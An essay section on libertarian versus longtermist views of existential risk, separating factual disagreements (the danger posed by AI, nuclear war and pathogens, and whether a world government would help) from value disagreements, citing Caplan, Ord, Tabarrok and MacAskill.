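### Which disagreements are about facts

Libertarians and longtermists disagree less about the chance of tyranny than about other risks. In his 2008 post, Caplan said that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear any of the others threatened his readers more than air travel. In another Econlib post, he rejected the idea that deterrence had made the Cold War safe. Ord, by contrast, rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. They differ partly because Caplan was considering threats to living people, while Ord was considering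 the loss of humanity's whole future. But they also disagree on the factual question of how dangerous AI and engineered pathogens are.

Whether a world government would make people safer is also a factual question. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok doubted that any familiar form of government would use mass surveillance to stop a deadly pandemic without causing more harm afterward. If he is right, caring more about future people strengthens the case against a world government, because such a government would put more of them at risk.

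The two camps are not united on the facts. MacAskill and his reviewer, both sympathetic to longtermism, give estimates of the chance of an AI takeover that differ more than tenfold, while Caplan's and Clare's estimates of the chance of tyranny differ less than twofold.

Some disagreements are about values, such as how much future people count, whether a contented but unfree world is worth having, and whether governments may violate liberty to prevent a disaster. One way to tell these from disagreements about probability is to ask whether someone would change sides after accepting the other side's probabilities. Caplan might, since he wrote that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. A libertarian who treats liberty as an absolute constraint would not, however high the risk of extinction.
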